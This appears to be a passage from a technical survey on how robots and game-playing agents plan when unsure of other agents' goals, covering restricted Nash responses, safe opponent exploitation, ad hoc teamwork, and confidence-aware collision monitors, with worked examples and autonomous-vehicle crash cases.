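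Calculating the best way to investigate what another agent wants is difficult because the planner has to consider what it might observe after each action, how its belief would change, and what it would do next. Other agents may also be learning from its behaviour. Peters and colleagues consider exact solutions to such games generally intractable, so they assume that the planner is uncertain before the branching time and certain after it.

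*Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) uses a different approximation, representing the agents' beliefs as bell-shaped distributions. In simulated car races, the planner could steer through zones where its sensors worked better, or push a rival into zones where the rival's sensors worked worse. It won 44% more races than a version without game theory, and 34% more than a version that did not plan around changes in its information.

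The cars were uncertain about physical conditions such as position, but had models of what the others wanted. The planner assumed that its belief about a rival matched the rival's belief about itself. This was often untrue in the races, since each car had its own observations, but the planner still did better. Schwarting and colleagues left out second-order beliefs because a distribution over other agents' distributions quickly becomes too large to compute with.

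Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, apply the idea directly to goals. Their robot looks for critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. It measures how informative a situation s is by adding up the differences between the predicted behaviour for every pair of goals:

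M(s) = Σ_{i<j} D(π_i, π_j),

where π_i gives the probability of each next action if the person has goal i, and D measures how far apart two such distributions are. If every goal leads to the same next action, M is zero and watching the person reveals nothing.

In a kitchen test, the robot and a person took turns preparing one of 30 possible meals, and only the person knew which. Suppose the ingredients collected so far could make a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both meals need, because putting something in the pan would be wrong for a salad. The person then has to put the kale in either the pan or the bowl, which reveals the meal.

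Fetching the ingredients is a hedge as well as a way to learn, because it is useful for both meals. Ghose and colleagues contrast this with planners that only maximise information, which can take many actions that don't help with the person's real goal. Their planner looks several moves ahead and weighs information against progress on the task. In simulation and on real robots, it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. It had a similar advantage in hide-and-seek, where the person had no wish to help.

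The robot knows all the possible goals in advance and assumes the person keeps the same one throughout. It also predicts what the person will do from fixed patterns of behaviour for each goal. A hider who realised what the robot was doing could bluff at a decision point, and the robot would infer the wrong goal.

Investigating another agent's aims can also be more intrusive than fetching ingredients. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) describes a robot that probes people's personalities by approaching them and observing how they react. In a user study, it could roughly infer participants' personalities. When participants had to probe a simulated person themselves, they all did so by moving closer, and one collided with the simulated person.

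## How can an agent protect itself when all its guesses may be wrong?

Creeping towards the gap protects A from both drivers in its hypothesis set, because A can see whether B is coming through while it still has time to drop back. Now suppose B is a third kind of driver, who waits until A moves and then goes. If A creeps, B accelerates into the gap just as A enters it, and A gets −40. If A waits, B waits too, and A gets −4.

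Suppose A puts 0.95 on "patient" among the drivers it knows about. Against those drivers, creeping gives −1.10 on average and waiting gives −3.90. If u is the probability of meeting the unforeseen driver, creeping is better than waiting when

−1.10(1 − u) − 40u > −3.90(1 − u) − 4u,

that is, when u is below 2.8/38.8, or about 7%. If A puts only 0.60 on "patient", the limit falls to under 4%.

A can't make this calculation for a driver it has never thought of. It could set aside some probability for "something else", but it would also have to guess what that driver would do. The 7% limit applies to a driver who punishes creeping, and a driver who behaved unexpectedly in another way would have a different limit.

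### Planning for the worst case

A planner can avoid using probabilities by choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. It can also choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| A's action | Patient B | Hurried B | B that waits, then goes | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | −40 | −40 | −40 | 38 |
| Wait | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
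| Creep | −1 | −3 | −40 | −40 | 36 |

Both rules recommend waiting. But if A leaves out the third driver, both recommend creeping, which has a worst payoff of −3 and a largest regret of 1 against the other two. Ignoring probabilities therefore doesn't protect A from a missing type if A considers only the types on its list.

In a game with a few fixed moves, the planner can instead consider everything the other player could do. This is harder on a road, where almost any manoeuvre could end in a crash if another driver behaved badly enough. In *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, Zhu and Lin (2025) keep the problem manageable by looking only one move ahead. They tested 13 planners on grids with up to 50 agents, each heading for its own destination. One planner, the safe-agent, rules out any move that another agent could immediately turn into a collision, then picks the remaining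 move that leaves it closest to its goal.

The safe-agent doesn't need a belief about where the other agents are going. The simple version can get stuck forever if another agent stops in its way, because it would rather stand still than take a longer route. A refined version treats an agent that hasn't moved for some time as an obstacle and goes around it. This version did well in most of the tests.

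### Trusting a model part of the time

Worst-case planning ignores what the planner has learned about the other agent. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, propose a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The planner assumes that the other agent will follow the planner's model of it with probability p, and will otherwise be free to choose any strategy and play the best response to the planner's own.

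*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that starts with a chance move only the other agent can see. The result determines whether that agent must follow the model or can choose freely. This is Harsanyi's lottery with two types, one of which has no fixed behaviour. The planner finds a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium.

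Suppose A and B play rock-paper-scissors for one point a round, and A's model is that B always plays rock.

| Probability that B follows the model | A's restricted Nash response | Average against constant rock | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

When p is below 1/3, a free B can play paper and scissors often enough to balance out the extra rock, so A gains nothing by favouring paper. In the middle range, A gives up a third of its possible winnings to remove two thirds of its possible loss. A could get the same worst case by always playing paper in a third of the rounds and using the equal mix in the rest, but it would win only 1/3 against constant rock, half as much as with the restricted Nash response.

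Johanson and colleagues prove that no other plan with an equal or better worst case can do better against the model. When B is free, it limits A to the worst-case payoff of A's plan. A's expected payoff is therefore p times its payoff against the model, plus 1 − p times its worst-case payoff. If another plan had an equal or better worst case and earned more against the model, its total would be higher, and A would have chosen it.

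They tested the method on two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They typically built each model from 5 million observed hands, then chose p so that the response could lose at most about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand in a simplified version of the game. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750. The table shows winnings in the same units against three of the programs they modelled. The last column averages their results against the other seven opponents.

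| Program modelled | A's strategy | Against that program | Against the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | Best response | 2,170 | −472 |
| A60 | Restricted Nash response | 582 | 7 |
| A60 | Near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 |
| PsOpti4 | Best response | 137 | −167 |
| PsOpti4 | Restricted Nash response | 85 | 37 |
| PsOpti4 | Near-equilibrium | 36 | 59 |
| S1399 | Best response | 118 | −30 |
| S1399 | Restricted Nash response | 112 | 50 |
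| S1399 | Near-equilibrium | 68 | 54 |

The restricted Nash response prevented the heavy losses that best responses suffered against opponents other than the one they modeled. But near-equilibrium play, which uses no model, did even better against those opponents. A model is therefore worth using only if the agent is likely enough to face the program it describes. The restricted Nash response does better than near-equilibrium play when that chance is above about 8% for A60, or about 31% for PsOpti4.

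The model also helps against opponents that resemble the one it describes. S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. When Johanson and colleagues tested responses against S1239, the one designed for S1399 won 105, compared with 111 for the one designed for S1239. With best responses, the same mismatch reduced winnings from 106 to 75.

They also built a player that switched between four restricted Nash responses based on its results. It won more against two programs it had no models of than the near-equilibrium player did. A similar player that switched between four best responses performed poorly.

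The method requires a lot of data. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that the response can also overfit the model, relying on chance patterns in the observations as if they were the opponent's habits.

### Risking only what the other player has given away

The planner still has to choose p, and a poor choice can leave it vulnerable. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a rule that sets the limit based on how the game has gone so far. As Damer and Gini (2017) explain in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, the player starts with an equilibrium strategy. If the opponent's mistakes give the player more than the equilibrium guarantees, it can use the surplus to exploit the opponent. Its expected loss can never exceed the expected gain it has already made.

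Suppose B has a fourth option in rock-paper-scissors, "fumble", which loses to everything. A begins by playing each of its three actions a third of the time. B fumbles in the first round, so A is one point ahead and can risk up to one point. If A now expects B to play rock, it can play paper. A wins another point if it is right. If B plays scissors, A loses the point and goes back to the equal mix, no worse off than at the start. B therefore can't profit overall by making deliberate mistakes to lure A away from the equal mix.

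In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this rule never lets A exploit anybody. The equal mix earns 0 on average whatever B does, so A gains no surplus to risk, even if B always plays rock. A's lucky wins don't count as surplus, because the rule uses expected winnings.

An older rule, safe policy selection, would let A play paper from the first round. Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed it in 2004. In round n, it raises the amount A may risk by 1/n plus any expected gains. Over 100 rounds, A might lose up to 5.2 points, or about 0.05 a round, in return for the chance to exploit a predictable opponent early.

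Both rules require knowing what an equilibrium strategy guarantees. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) points out that safe exploitation has succeeded in small games, where the equilibrium is typically known in advance. Strong no-limit poker programs rely on approximate equilibria of simplified games, and an opponent may already be able to exploit those approximations. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the player more exploitable than it would otherwise have been.

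### When the other agent is not an enemy

Poker and rock-paper-scissors are zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses, so an opponent who does the best for itself also does the worst to the planner. When interests partly overlap, as they do between drivers, the action that is best for the other agent may not be the worst for the planner, and some of the guarantees no longer hold.

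The guarantee for the restricted Nash response may not hold outside zero-sum games. Its proof assumes that an opponent who is free to choose a strategy will minimize the planner's payoff, but an opponent who only wants to help itself may do something quite different. Damer and Gini also show that in these games, putting more weight on a prediction can make the planner do worse when that prediction is correct. The extra weight can move the modified game to an equilibrium where the opponent's behaviour suits the planner better, so the planner adjusts to that behaviour instead of the prediction.

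Maximin still gives a valid lower limit on an agent's payoff in any game, as do rules that cap the loss relative to that limit. But the limit may be too low to be useful. Suppose one kind of driver hits A whatever A does. Every action then has a worst payoff of −40, so a rule that compares only worst payoffs would let A go first in front of a hurried driver.

Planning for the worst can also make two players miss most of what they could gain. Damer and Gini tested several methods on the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 1 more and the other gets 1 less. Naming 1 guarantees a payoff of at least 1, and no other choice guarantees more. But if a player visibly commits to 10, a self-interested partner does best by naming 9 or 10, which gives the first player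 8 or 10. In the tests, the methods that planned like a leader did well against a partner who always chose its best response. The restricted Nash response quickly reached the equilibrium where both name 1.

### Leading a follower who may deviate

One of the leader-like methods was Damer and Gini's own restricted Stackelberg response with safety. The planner gives probability w to its prediction. If the prediction is wrong, it assumes that the other player will see the planner's strategy and choose its own best response. The planner also limits how far its payoff could fall below the maximin guarantee if the other player did something else.

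They illustrate the method with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which some pairs of moves give both players a bonus and others give both a penalty. A predicts that B will play rock. A's best response is a move called Spock, which earns 1.5 if the prediction is right but −0.5 if B best-responds to Spock instead. If A plays Spock 60% of the time and scissors 40%, it earns 0.7 in both cases. With a loose safety limit, the method has A play this mixture when w is below 0.6 and Spock alone when w is above 0.6.

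The 0.7 assumes that B picks rock, but against this mixture B earns 0.3 from either rock or paper. If B picks paper, A gets −0.1. A can avoid relying on how B breaks the tie by playing Spock 58% of the time instead of 60%. Rock then earns B at least 0.1 more than any other move, and A earns 0.66 if B plays it.

In a robust leader-follower plan, the leader builds in a margin for error by allowing for any response that is nearly as good for the follower as the best one. The leader then chooses the plan whose worst outcome across these responses is best for the leader. In 2010, James Pita and colleagues adapted leader-follower planning to human followers, allowing for their mistakes in reasoning and limited observation of the leader's strategy.

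A margin protects the leader only from small errors. It doesn't help with the driver who is looking at a phone and never sees A's move. In that case, A needs the separate limit on its worst-case loss, or some way to check that B has seen the move.

In Damer and Gini's tests, their method took 10 to 20 rounds to recognise an opponent that always chose its best response. It reacted more slowly to an opponent that behaved predictably for 50 rounds and then began to exploit what it had observed. By then, the method had become confident in its prediction and had built up a large allowance for risk.

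### Partners nobody can work with

Worst-case planning has a particular problem in teamwork because the worst possible partner is a saboteur who ruins the task whatever the planner does. An agent that trains only with saboteurs gets the same bad result every time, so it never learns which actions would help a more reasonable partner.

Regret avoids this problem because it measures only what the planner could have changed. If a driver would hit A no matter what A does, A's regret is 0 for every action, so that driver has no effect on the choice. Waiting still has the lowest maximum regret in the merging game.

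*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies both criteria to ad hoc teamwork, in which agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand. Researchers often train an agent with a collection of partners, all weighted equally. Villin and colleagues instead let an imaginary adversary choose the weights. Throughout training, the agent learns to do better with the current mixture of partners, and the adversary shifts weight towards those with whom the agent has the lowest payoff or the highest regret.

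If the payoff version finds an exact solution, the agent's average payoff with any mixture of the training partners is at least as high as with the adversary's mixture. The regret version gives a similar upper limit on average regret, but it takes much more computation because the agent has to know the best possible result with each partner.

They first tested both versions on three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each round had the same payoffs as the earlier prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual cooperation earned each player 4 instead of 3. The training partners followed nine strategies, including constant cooperation, constant defection and tit-for-tat. The 512 new partners followed randomly varied versions of these strategies.

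| Training method | Average, training partners | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average, new partners | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Worst-case payoff | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Copies of itself only | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

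The agent trained for the worst-case payoff mostly defected. Its adversary kept pairing it with a constant defector, so it never learned how to play with a partner willing to cooperate. Its largest regret was 9, the amount each of two constant defectors loses by earning 3 instead of 12. With the training partners, its average payoff was only slightly higher than the 7.40 that Villin and colleagues recorded for random play.

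The paper also proves a guarantee for partners outside the training set. If every new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, the worst payoff can fall by at most εT²R/2, where T is the number of rounds and R is the largest payoff in a round. In this test, ε was 0.5, T was 3 and R was 5, so the guarantee allows a fall of up to 11.25 from a worst payoff of 3. Payoffs can't go below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing here, and the good results with new partners are only experimental evidence.

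The second test used a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. Villin and colleagues trained one set of partners for the agent to learn with and another to test it, varying how much each partner valued the other player's rewards and how strongly it avoided losses. With the test partners, training for the worst-case payoff gave an average score of 196 and a lowest score of 66. Training for regret gave 172 and 65, and equal weights gave 151 and 34.

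Training for the worst case even produced a higher average score with the original training partners than training with equal weights did, 267 compared with 210. This wouldn't happen if both agents had learned as well as possible, because equal weighting directly optimizes that average. Villin and colleagues suggest that the adversary helped the agent learn faster by concentrating on partners the agent found difficult. The scores therefore reflect better training as well as greater robustness, and they come from only three training runs per method.

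### Changing policy only when the data support it

An agent that already has a working policy can keep it until there is good evidence that another would be safe. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for this based on Seldonian optimisation, which lets users specify unwanted behaviour and how sure they want to be of avoiding it.

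The method takes recordings of the agent working with its teammates under known policies, a set of candidate policies, a list of possible teammate types and a required standard of behaviour. It uses some of the recordings to estimate how the environment works and which type each teammate is. It uses the rest to calculate a cautious lower limit on how well each candidate would behave, and rejects every candidate whose lower limit doesn't meet the standard. It then returns the remaining candidate with the highest expected reward, or "No Solution" if none remain.

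To judge a policy that the agent hasn't tried, the method gives more weight to recorded episodes in which the agent acted as the candidate would have acted. For each episode, it multiplies together the ratios

P(action | candidate policy) / P(action | recorded policy).

If the teammates would behave the same way under both policies, their probabilities cancel out. A wrong guess about their types then doesn't bias the estimate, even if the hypothesis set is incomplete. It only makes the estimate less precise, so the method needs more data before it can approve a candidate.

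However, the method assumes that teammates don't change over time, and that their choices in a given situation don't depend on which policy the agent follows. It also needs recordings of the relevant actions. If A has always waited, reweighting the recordings won't reveal a driver who would go as soon as A crept forward.

Zorzi and colleagues tested the method in three environments:

- **Chain World:** Three agents advance through ten states only if they all choose the same action. With 20 to 2,000 recorded episodes, the method never chose a policy that failed the standard. A method that simply took the policy with the best estimated reward did so in about 10% to 25% of runs.
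- **A cooperative version of blackjack:** Two players draw a card or stop only if they agree. The method needed at least 5,000 episodes before it started choosing policies. With very little data, one version occasionally chose a bad policy because it used a common statistical approximation that works better with larger samples.
- **Level-Based Foraging:** Two players have to combine their strengths to collect food. The method never chose a bad policy, but it needed at least 5,000 episodes to find good ones consistently. With 10,000 episodes, the less cautious version found one about 75% of the time.

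In the foraging test, the unprotected method also stopped choosing bad policies once it had 5,000 episodes. Policies in that test were judged by their reward, so accurate reward estimates were enough to meet the standard. The guarantee was most useful with smaller datasets, where the protected method often found no solution.

The list of possible types also included the teammates' real types in all three environments. The tests therefore don't show how much extra data the method would need if the list were wrong.

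### What protection costs when the belief is right

Protection lowers the agent's payoff when its original belief is correct and raises it when the belief is wrong. Comparing the loss with the gain shows how likely an error must be for protection to increase the agent's average payoff.

| Protection | Belief right: unprotected, protected | Belief wrong: unprotected, protected | Pays if the chance of error is above |
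|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting instead of creeping | −1.10, −3.90 | −40, −4 | 7% |
| Restricted Nash response, S1399 modelled | 118, 112 | −30, 50 | 7% |
| Leader-style mixture in the five-move game | 1.5, 0.7 | −0.5, 0.7 | 40% |
| Worst-case training, prisoner's dilemma | 8.54, 7.69 | 2.00, 3.00 | 46% |
| Restricted Nash response, A60 modelled | 2,170, 582 | −472, 7 | 77% |

"Wrong" means something different in each row. In the merging game, B is the driver who waits and then goes. In poker, the opponent is one of the other seven, chosen at random. In the five-move game, B best-responds to A. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent meets its worst training partner.

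The same method gives very different results in the two poker rows. S1399 has small weaknesses that a cautious strategy can exploit almost fully. A60's weaknesses are enormous, but only a strategy that is itself easy to exploit can take full advantage of them. A player who expected to meet A60 even a quarter of the time would do slightly better on average with the unprotected best response, provided it could withstand the losses between those meetings.

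In the prisoner's dilemma, training to reduce regret lowered the average payoff with the training partners by 0.31, compared with 0.85 for training to raise the worst-case payoff. It also reduced the largest regret from 4.97 to 3.79. But it raised the worst payoff only from 2.00 to 2.26, so it would be a poor choice if the main aim were to avoid very low payoffs.

The main drawback of safe exploitation and Seldonian learning is that they take time. Against a player who always chooses rock, Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule gives up one point in every round, however long the game lasts. A Seldonian agent keeps its old policy until it has enough recordings to justify a change. In the two larger tests, collecting them took thousands of episodes, even though the list of teammate types was correct.

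## How does belief mismatch affect physical safety?

Safe exploitation and Seldonian learning limit an agent's losses over many encounters, but a car has to avoid a crash in every encounter, including its first with an unfamiliar driver. Engineers therefore often add a safety monitor, a separate program that takes control from the planner when a collision is close. The monitor also relies on assumptions about what other people might do, so it can fail if those assumptions are wrong.

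### Cars that misjudged who would yield

On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car in Mountain View, California, pulled out to get around sandbags and hit the side of a city bus. The car was moving at 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph, and nobody was hurt. Google said the car had predicted that the bus would yield, CBS News reported in *DMV*. The safety driver expected the same, according to *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016). Google later changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield, according to *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Associated Press, 2016).

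A robotaxi made the opposite mistake in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A car was edging out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane, and the software predicted that it would keep going. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered to the right, but the other car stopped to let it pass. The robotaxi then braked hard but still hit the car. Nobody was hurt in this crash either. The robotaxi's operator, Zoox, recalled the software on 270 vehicles. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" that could occur at speeds above 40 mph.

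Assuming that others won't yield is not always safe. A car that swerves to avoid someone it expects to keep moving can hit them if they stop.

In both crashes, the software was predicting what the other vehicle would do, so it had detected that vehicle. Later in May 2025, Zoox recalled software for a different kind of fault, a failure of perception. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying beside a stopped or very slow vehicle and then drive off. A better model of what people want would not have helped with that fault.

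Some cases are harder to classify, such as the robotaxi developer Avride's recall of its software in August 2026. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, said the software might change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance. A wrong prediction could cause that behaviour, but so could a missed detection or a fault in the planner.

### How a safety monitor works

A monitor works out in advance which situations are already too dangerous. For each situation x, which includes everyone's position and speed, let g(x) be the distance between the robot and the other agent minus the smallest distance that counts as safe. The monitor then calculates V(x), the smallest margin the robot can guarantee from that point on if the other agent does its worst. In its simplest form,

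V(x) = min{ g(x), max_r min_h V(next x) },

where r is the robot's next action and h is the other agent's. The robot picks the action that keeps the margin as large as possible, and the calculation assumes that the other agent will pick the one that makes it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, even if the other agent is an ordinary driver who would much rather not crash.

If V(x) is negative, the other agent can force a collision whatever the robot does. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun et al., 2021) calls the set of such situations the backward reachable tube. Outside the tube, the robot always has a way to stay safe, so the monitor can let the planner control the robot until the robot reaches the edge of the tube. The monitor then takes over and chooses the action that best preserves the safety margin.

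Suppose a robot car is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) towards a driveway where another car is waiting. The robot can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 20²/12, or about 33 metres, to stop. The other car needs 1 second to pull out and block the lane. If it pulls out when the robot is more than 33 metres away, the robot can stop in time. If the robot is less than 20 metres away, it will be past before the other car blocks the lane. Between 20 and 33 metres, the robot can do neither, so this stretch of road is the unsafe set at that speed. (The example ignores swerving, reaction time and the length of the cars.)

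A monitor that allows for the other car pulling out at any moment takes over 33 metres from the driveway and brakes hard. It can release the brakes when the robot has slowed to 12 m/s (27 mph), when the robot is 12 metres from the driveway and will be past it in 1 second.

### The cost of allowing for everything

The robot in this example would brake from 45 to 27 mph at every driveway where a car was waiting. In dense traffic, a similar monitor might never let the robot merge, because some driver could always accelerate into the gap. Tian and colleagues call this the "frozen robot" problem. The result resembles the deadlocks that wrong beliefs caused in the lane-change study, but here the robot stops because it considers too many possibilities.

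Excess caution can also injure people. NHTSA investigated hard braking by Zoox vehicles and found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users such as motorcyclists. Three of the four caused injuries. In its recall documents, Zoox described one crash in which a motorcycle hit a test vehicle from behind after the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside.

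The monitor could instead rely on a prediction that the car in the driveway will stay where it is. The unsafe set then disappears, and the robot drives past at full speed. But the monitor's guarantee now holds only if the prediction is correct. If the car pulls out when the robot is 25 metres away, the robot will hit it at 10 m/s (22 mph) even with full braking.

A crash in June 2022 shows how a safety feature can fail when a car mispredicts what another driver will do. A driverless car from the robotaxi company Cruise was turning left across oncoming traffic when a car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), its software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a head-on collision.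 The other car went straight on and hit the rear of the stationary Cruise car.

The police placed most of the blame on the other driver, and Cruise reported that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. Still, once the car was in the middle of the junction, the right emergency action depended on which way the oncoming car would go. To be safe either way, a monitor would have had to act earlier, perhaps before the turn began.

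### Measuring how well the model fits

A monitor can trust its prediction while the other person behaves as expected and become more cautious when they don't. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed this idea for a small drone flying near someone on foot. The drone has a model of where the person wants to go, which gives each possible step u a value Q(u). It predicts that the person will take step u with a probability proportional to

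e^(βQ(u)).

When β is large, the person almost always takes the best step according to the model. When β is zero, every step is equally likely. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how much the drone should rely on its model, since someone may look irrational only because the drone's model doesn't include their goal.

The drone considers about ten values of β and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after every step. A simplified version with two values, 10 and 0.05, shows how quickly it can lose confidence in a high β. Suppose the person can walk straight to the goal, with a value of 0, or step aside, with a value of −1. Under β = 10, they walk straight more than 99.99% of the time, and under β = 0.05, about 51% of the time. If the drone starts with even odds, ten straight steps raise its probability for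 β = 10 to 99.9%. A single step aside then reduces it to about 7%.

The low value of β works as a catch-all hypothesis, under which the person might do almost anything.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method in simulation with 48 recorded walks by 16 people. They compared it with two versions of the drone that kept β fixed, one at 10 and one at 0.05.

- **Direct walks to a known goal:** All three versions performed about equally well.
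- **Walks around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about:** The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance. Both fixed versions came closer to the person, and both took longer to reach their destination.
- **Walks that ended at a goal missing from the drone's list:** All three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone arrived several seconds sooner.

The people in these simulations were recordings, so they could not react to the drone. The method also assumes that people do not react to the robot, which is reasonable for a small drone but less so for a car.

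The drone rejects any plan with more than a 1% chance of collision at any single future moment. It calculates that chance from its own model, including its belief about β. The limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic but expect frequent replanning to reduce the danger.

### Confidence in a driver who reacts

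Tian and colleagues adapted the method for cars, where drivers respond to one another. They model each interaction as a leader-follower game in which the robot is uncertain of the other driver's role. The robot considers both roles, each with three possible values of β, and updates its belief about the six combinations as it observes the other car.

The robot uses this belief to predict how the other driver might steer and accelerate over the next 2 seconds. It discards any predicted path with a probability of 0.001 or less, then finds the most extreme steering and acceleration in the remaining paths. The monitor guards against all steering and acceleration between those extremes. If the driver behaves like a cooperative follower, the range narrows and the unsafe set shrinks. If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, β falls, all paths become about equally likely, and the monitor returns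 to guarding against almost any steering and acceleration.

The simulations covered a roundabout and a highway lane change, with 20 interactions for each kind of driver. The table shows the safety override rate, which is how often the monitor took control from the planner.

| Situation | Other driver | Guards against every action | Confidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
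| Roundabout | Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout | Distracted, never reacts | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Highway | Follows the model | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Highway | Follows it imperfectly | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Highway | Distracted, never reacts | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The confidence-aware monitor intervened much less often than the worst-case monitor with drivers who fitted the model, and about as often with drivers who didn't. Neither monitor allowed a collision. But a monitor that failed in one encounter out of ten would have about a 12% chance of getting through 20 encounters without a crash, so the tests don't show that either monitor is safe enough for a real road.

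Two further tests showed why the monitor needs both the confidence estimate and the leader-follower model. Without the confidence estimate, the monitor relied entirely on the leader-follower model, and the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. When the monitor kept the confidence estimate but used a model in which drivers ignore the robot, there were no collisions, but the override rate with a cooperative driver was 24.7. That model could not explain the driver's attempts to make room, so the robot's confidence in it stayed low.

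Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between human drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The confidence-aware monitor flagged some of them as unsafe, though fewer than the worst-case monitor did. Even a monitor given the full range of the other driver's actions over the next 2 seconds was more cautious than the drivers. People regularly put themselves in positions where another driver could force a crash and rely on that driver not to, much as they do when they pass driveways at full speed.

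The guarantee holds only if the other driver's actions stay within the range the monitor guards against. A distracted driver who never reacts provides evidence from the start that the model fits poorly, but one who does exactly what the model predicts and then suddenly swerves provides no such evidence until the swerve begins, when it may be too late.

### Including the belief in the game

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deception Game* that safety monitors usually treat the robot's current belief as fixed. The monitors account for how the cars will move over the next few seconds, but not for what the robot will learn in that time.

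In the driveway example, suppose drivers who are about to pull out always edge forward first, and the robot notices at once. Let w be the time in seconds between the first movement and the moment the other car blocks the lane. The robot can either stop or get past in time at any speed up to 12w metres per second. With w = 1 second, as before, the limit is 12 m/s. With 1.67 seconds, it is 20 m/s, so two thirds of a second of extra warning lets the robot pass without slowing down. A monitor that doesn't account for future learning can't use that warning, so it has to either brake before the driveway or leave the danger out of its calculations.

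The Deception Game adds the robot's belief b to the situation. The calculation becomes

V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max_r min_h V(next x, next b) },

where the other agent can now choose only actions that are available to some type with a probability of at least ε under b. The next belief depends on what the robot observes, so each action by the other agent changes both the physical situation and what the robot will guard against next. Types below the threshold are not gone for good, because new evidence can bring them back. The full version also rewards the robot for reaching its destination.

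The calculation assumes that the other agent will try to mislead the robot. A driver might edge forward and stop several times to keep the robot uncertain, and the robot needs a safe response to that too. The robot can also act to learn more. In one simulation, a robot car couldn't tell whether someone crossing the road was on foot or riding a Segway. The person kept switching between movements typical of each. The car steered left, which drew the person towards it and revealed that they were on foot. A pedestrian couldn't move back as fast as a Segway rider could, so the car turned right and passed safely in front.

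Hu and colleagues prove that the robot can always reach its destination safely if it starts where V is not negative and the other agent never does something that only types below ε would do. They call this threshold rule for the other agent the inference hypothesis.

That assumption is demanding when ε = 0.2, the value in one test. If the robot's probabilities are accurate, a type it considers 15% likely will be the true one 15% of the time. The rule is reasonable only if an agent of that type would reveal its type before doing anything that the likelier types couldn't do.

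### How well the guarantee holds up

The first test used a simplified version of the crossing, which a computer could solve almost exactly. In 1,000 trials where the person obeyed the rule, the Deception Game had no failures and took 4.73 seconds on average. A planner that guarded against every type also had no failures but took 6.27 seconds. A planner that considered only the most likely type took 4.49 seconds and failed in 11% of trials. A contingency planner, which ignored types below the threshold but guarded against the rest, took 5.2 seconds and failed in 3.1% of trials.

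When the person could also act like types with a probability as low as 0.05, the Deception Game failed in 3.3% of trials and the contingency planner in 3.7%. The difference of 4 failures in 1,000 is too small to show that either is safer. The planner that guarded against every type still had no failures.

The full version of the crossing also included nine possible destinations for the person. An exact solution would have taken far too much computation, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate one. The table shows how often each planner failed in 1,000 trials.

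| Person's behaviour | Most likely type only | Contingency | Guards against every type | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, obeys the rule | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Deceptive, can break the rule | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Hostile, but not deceptive | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
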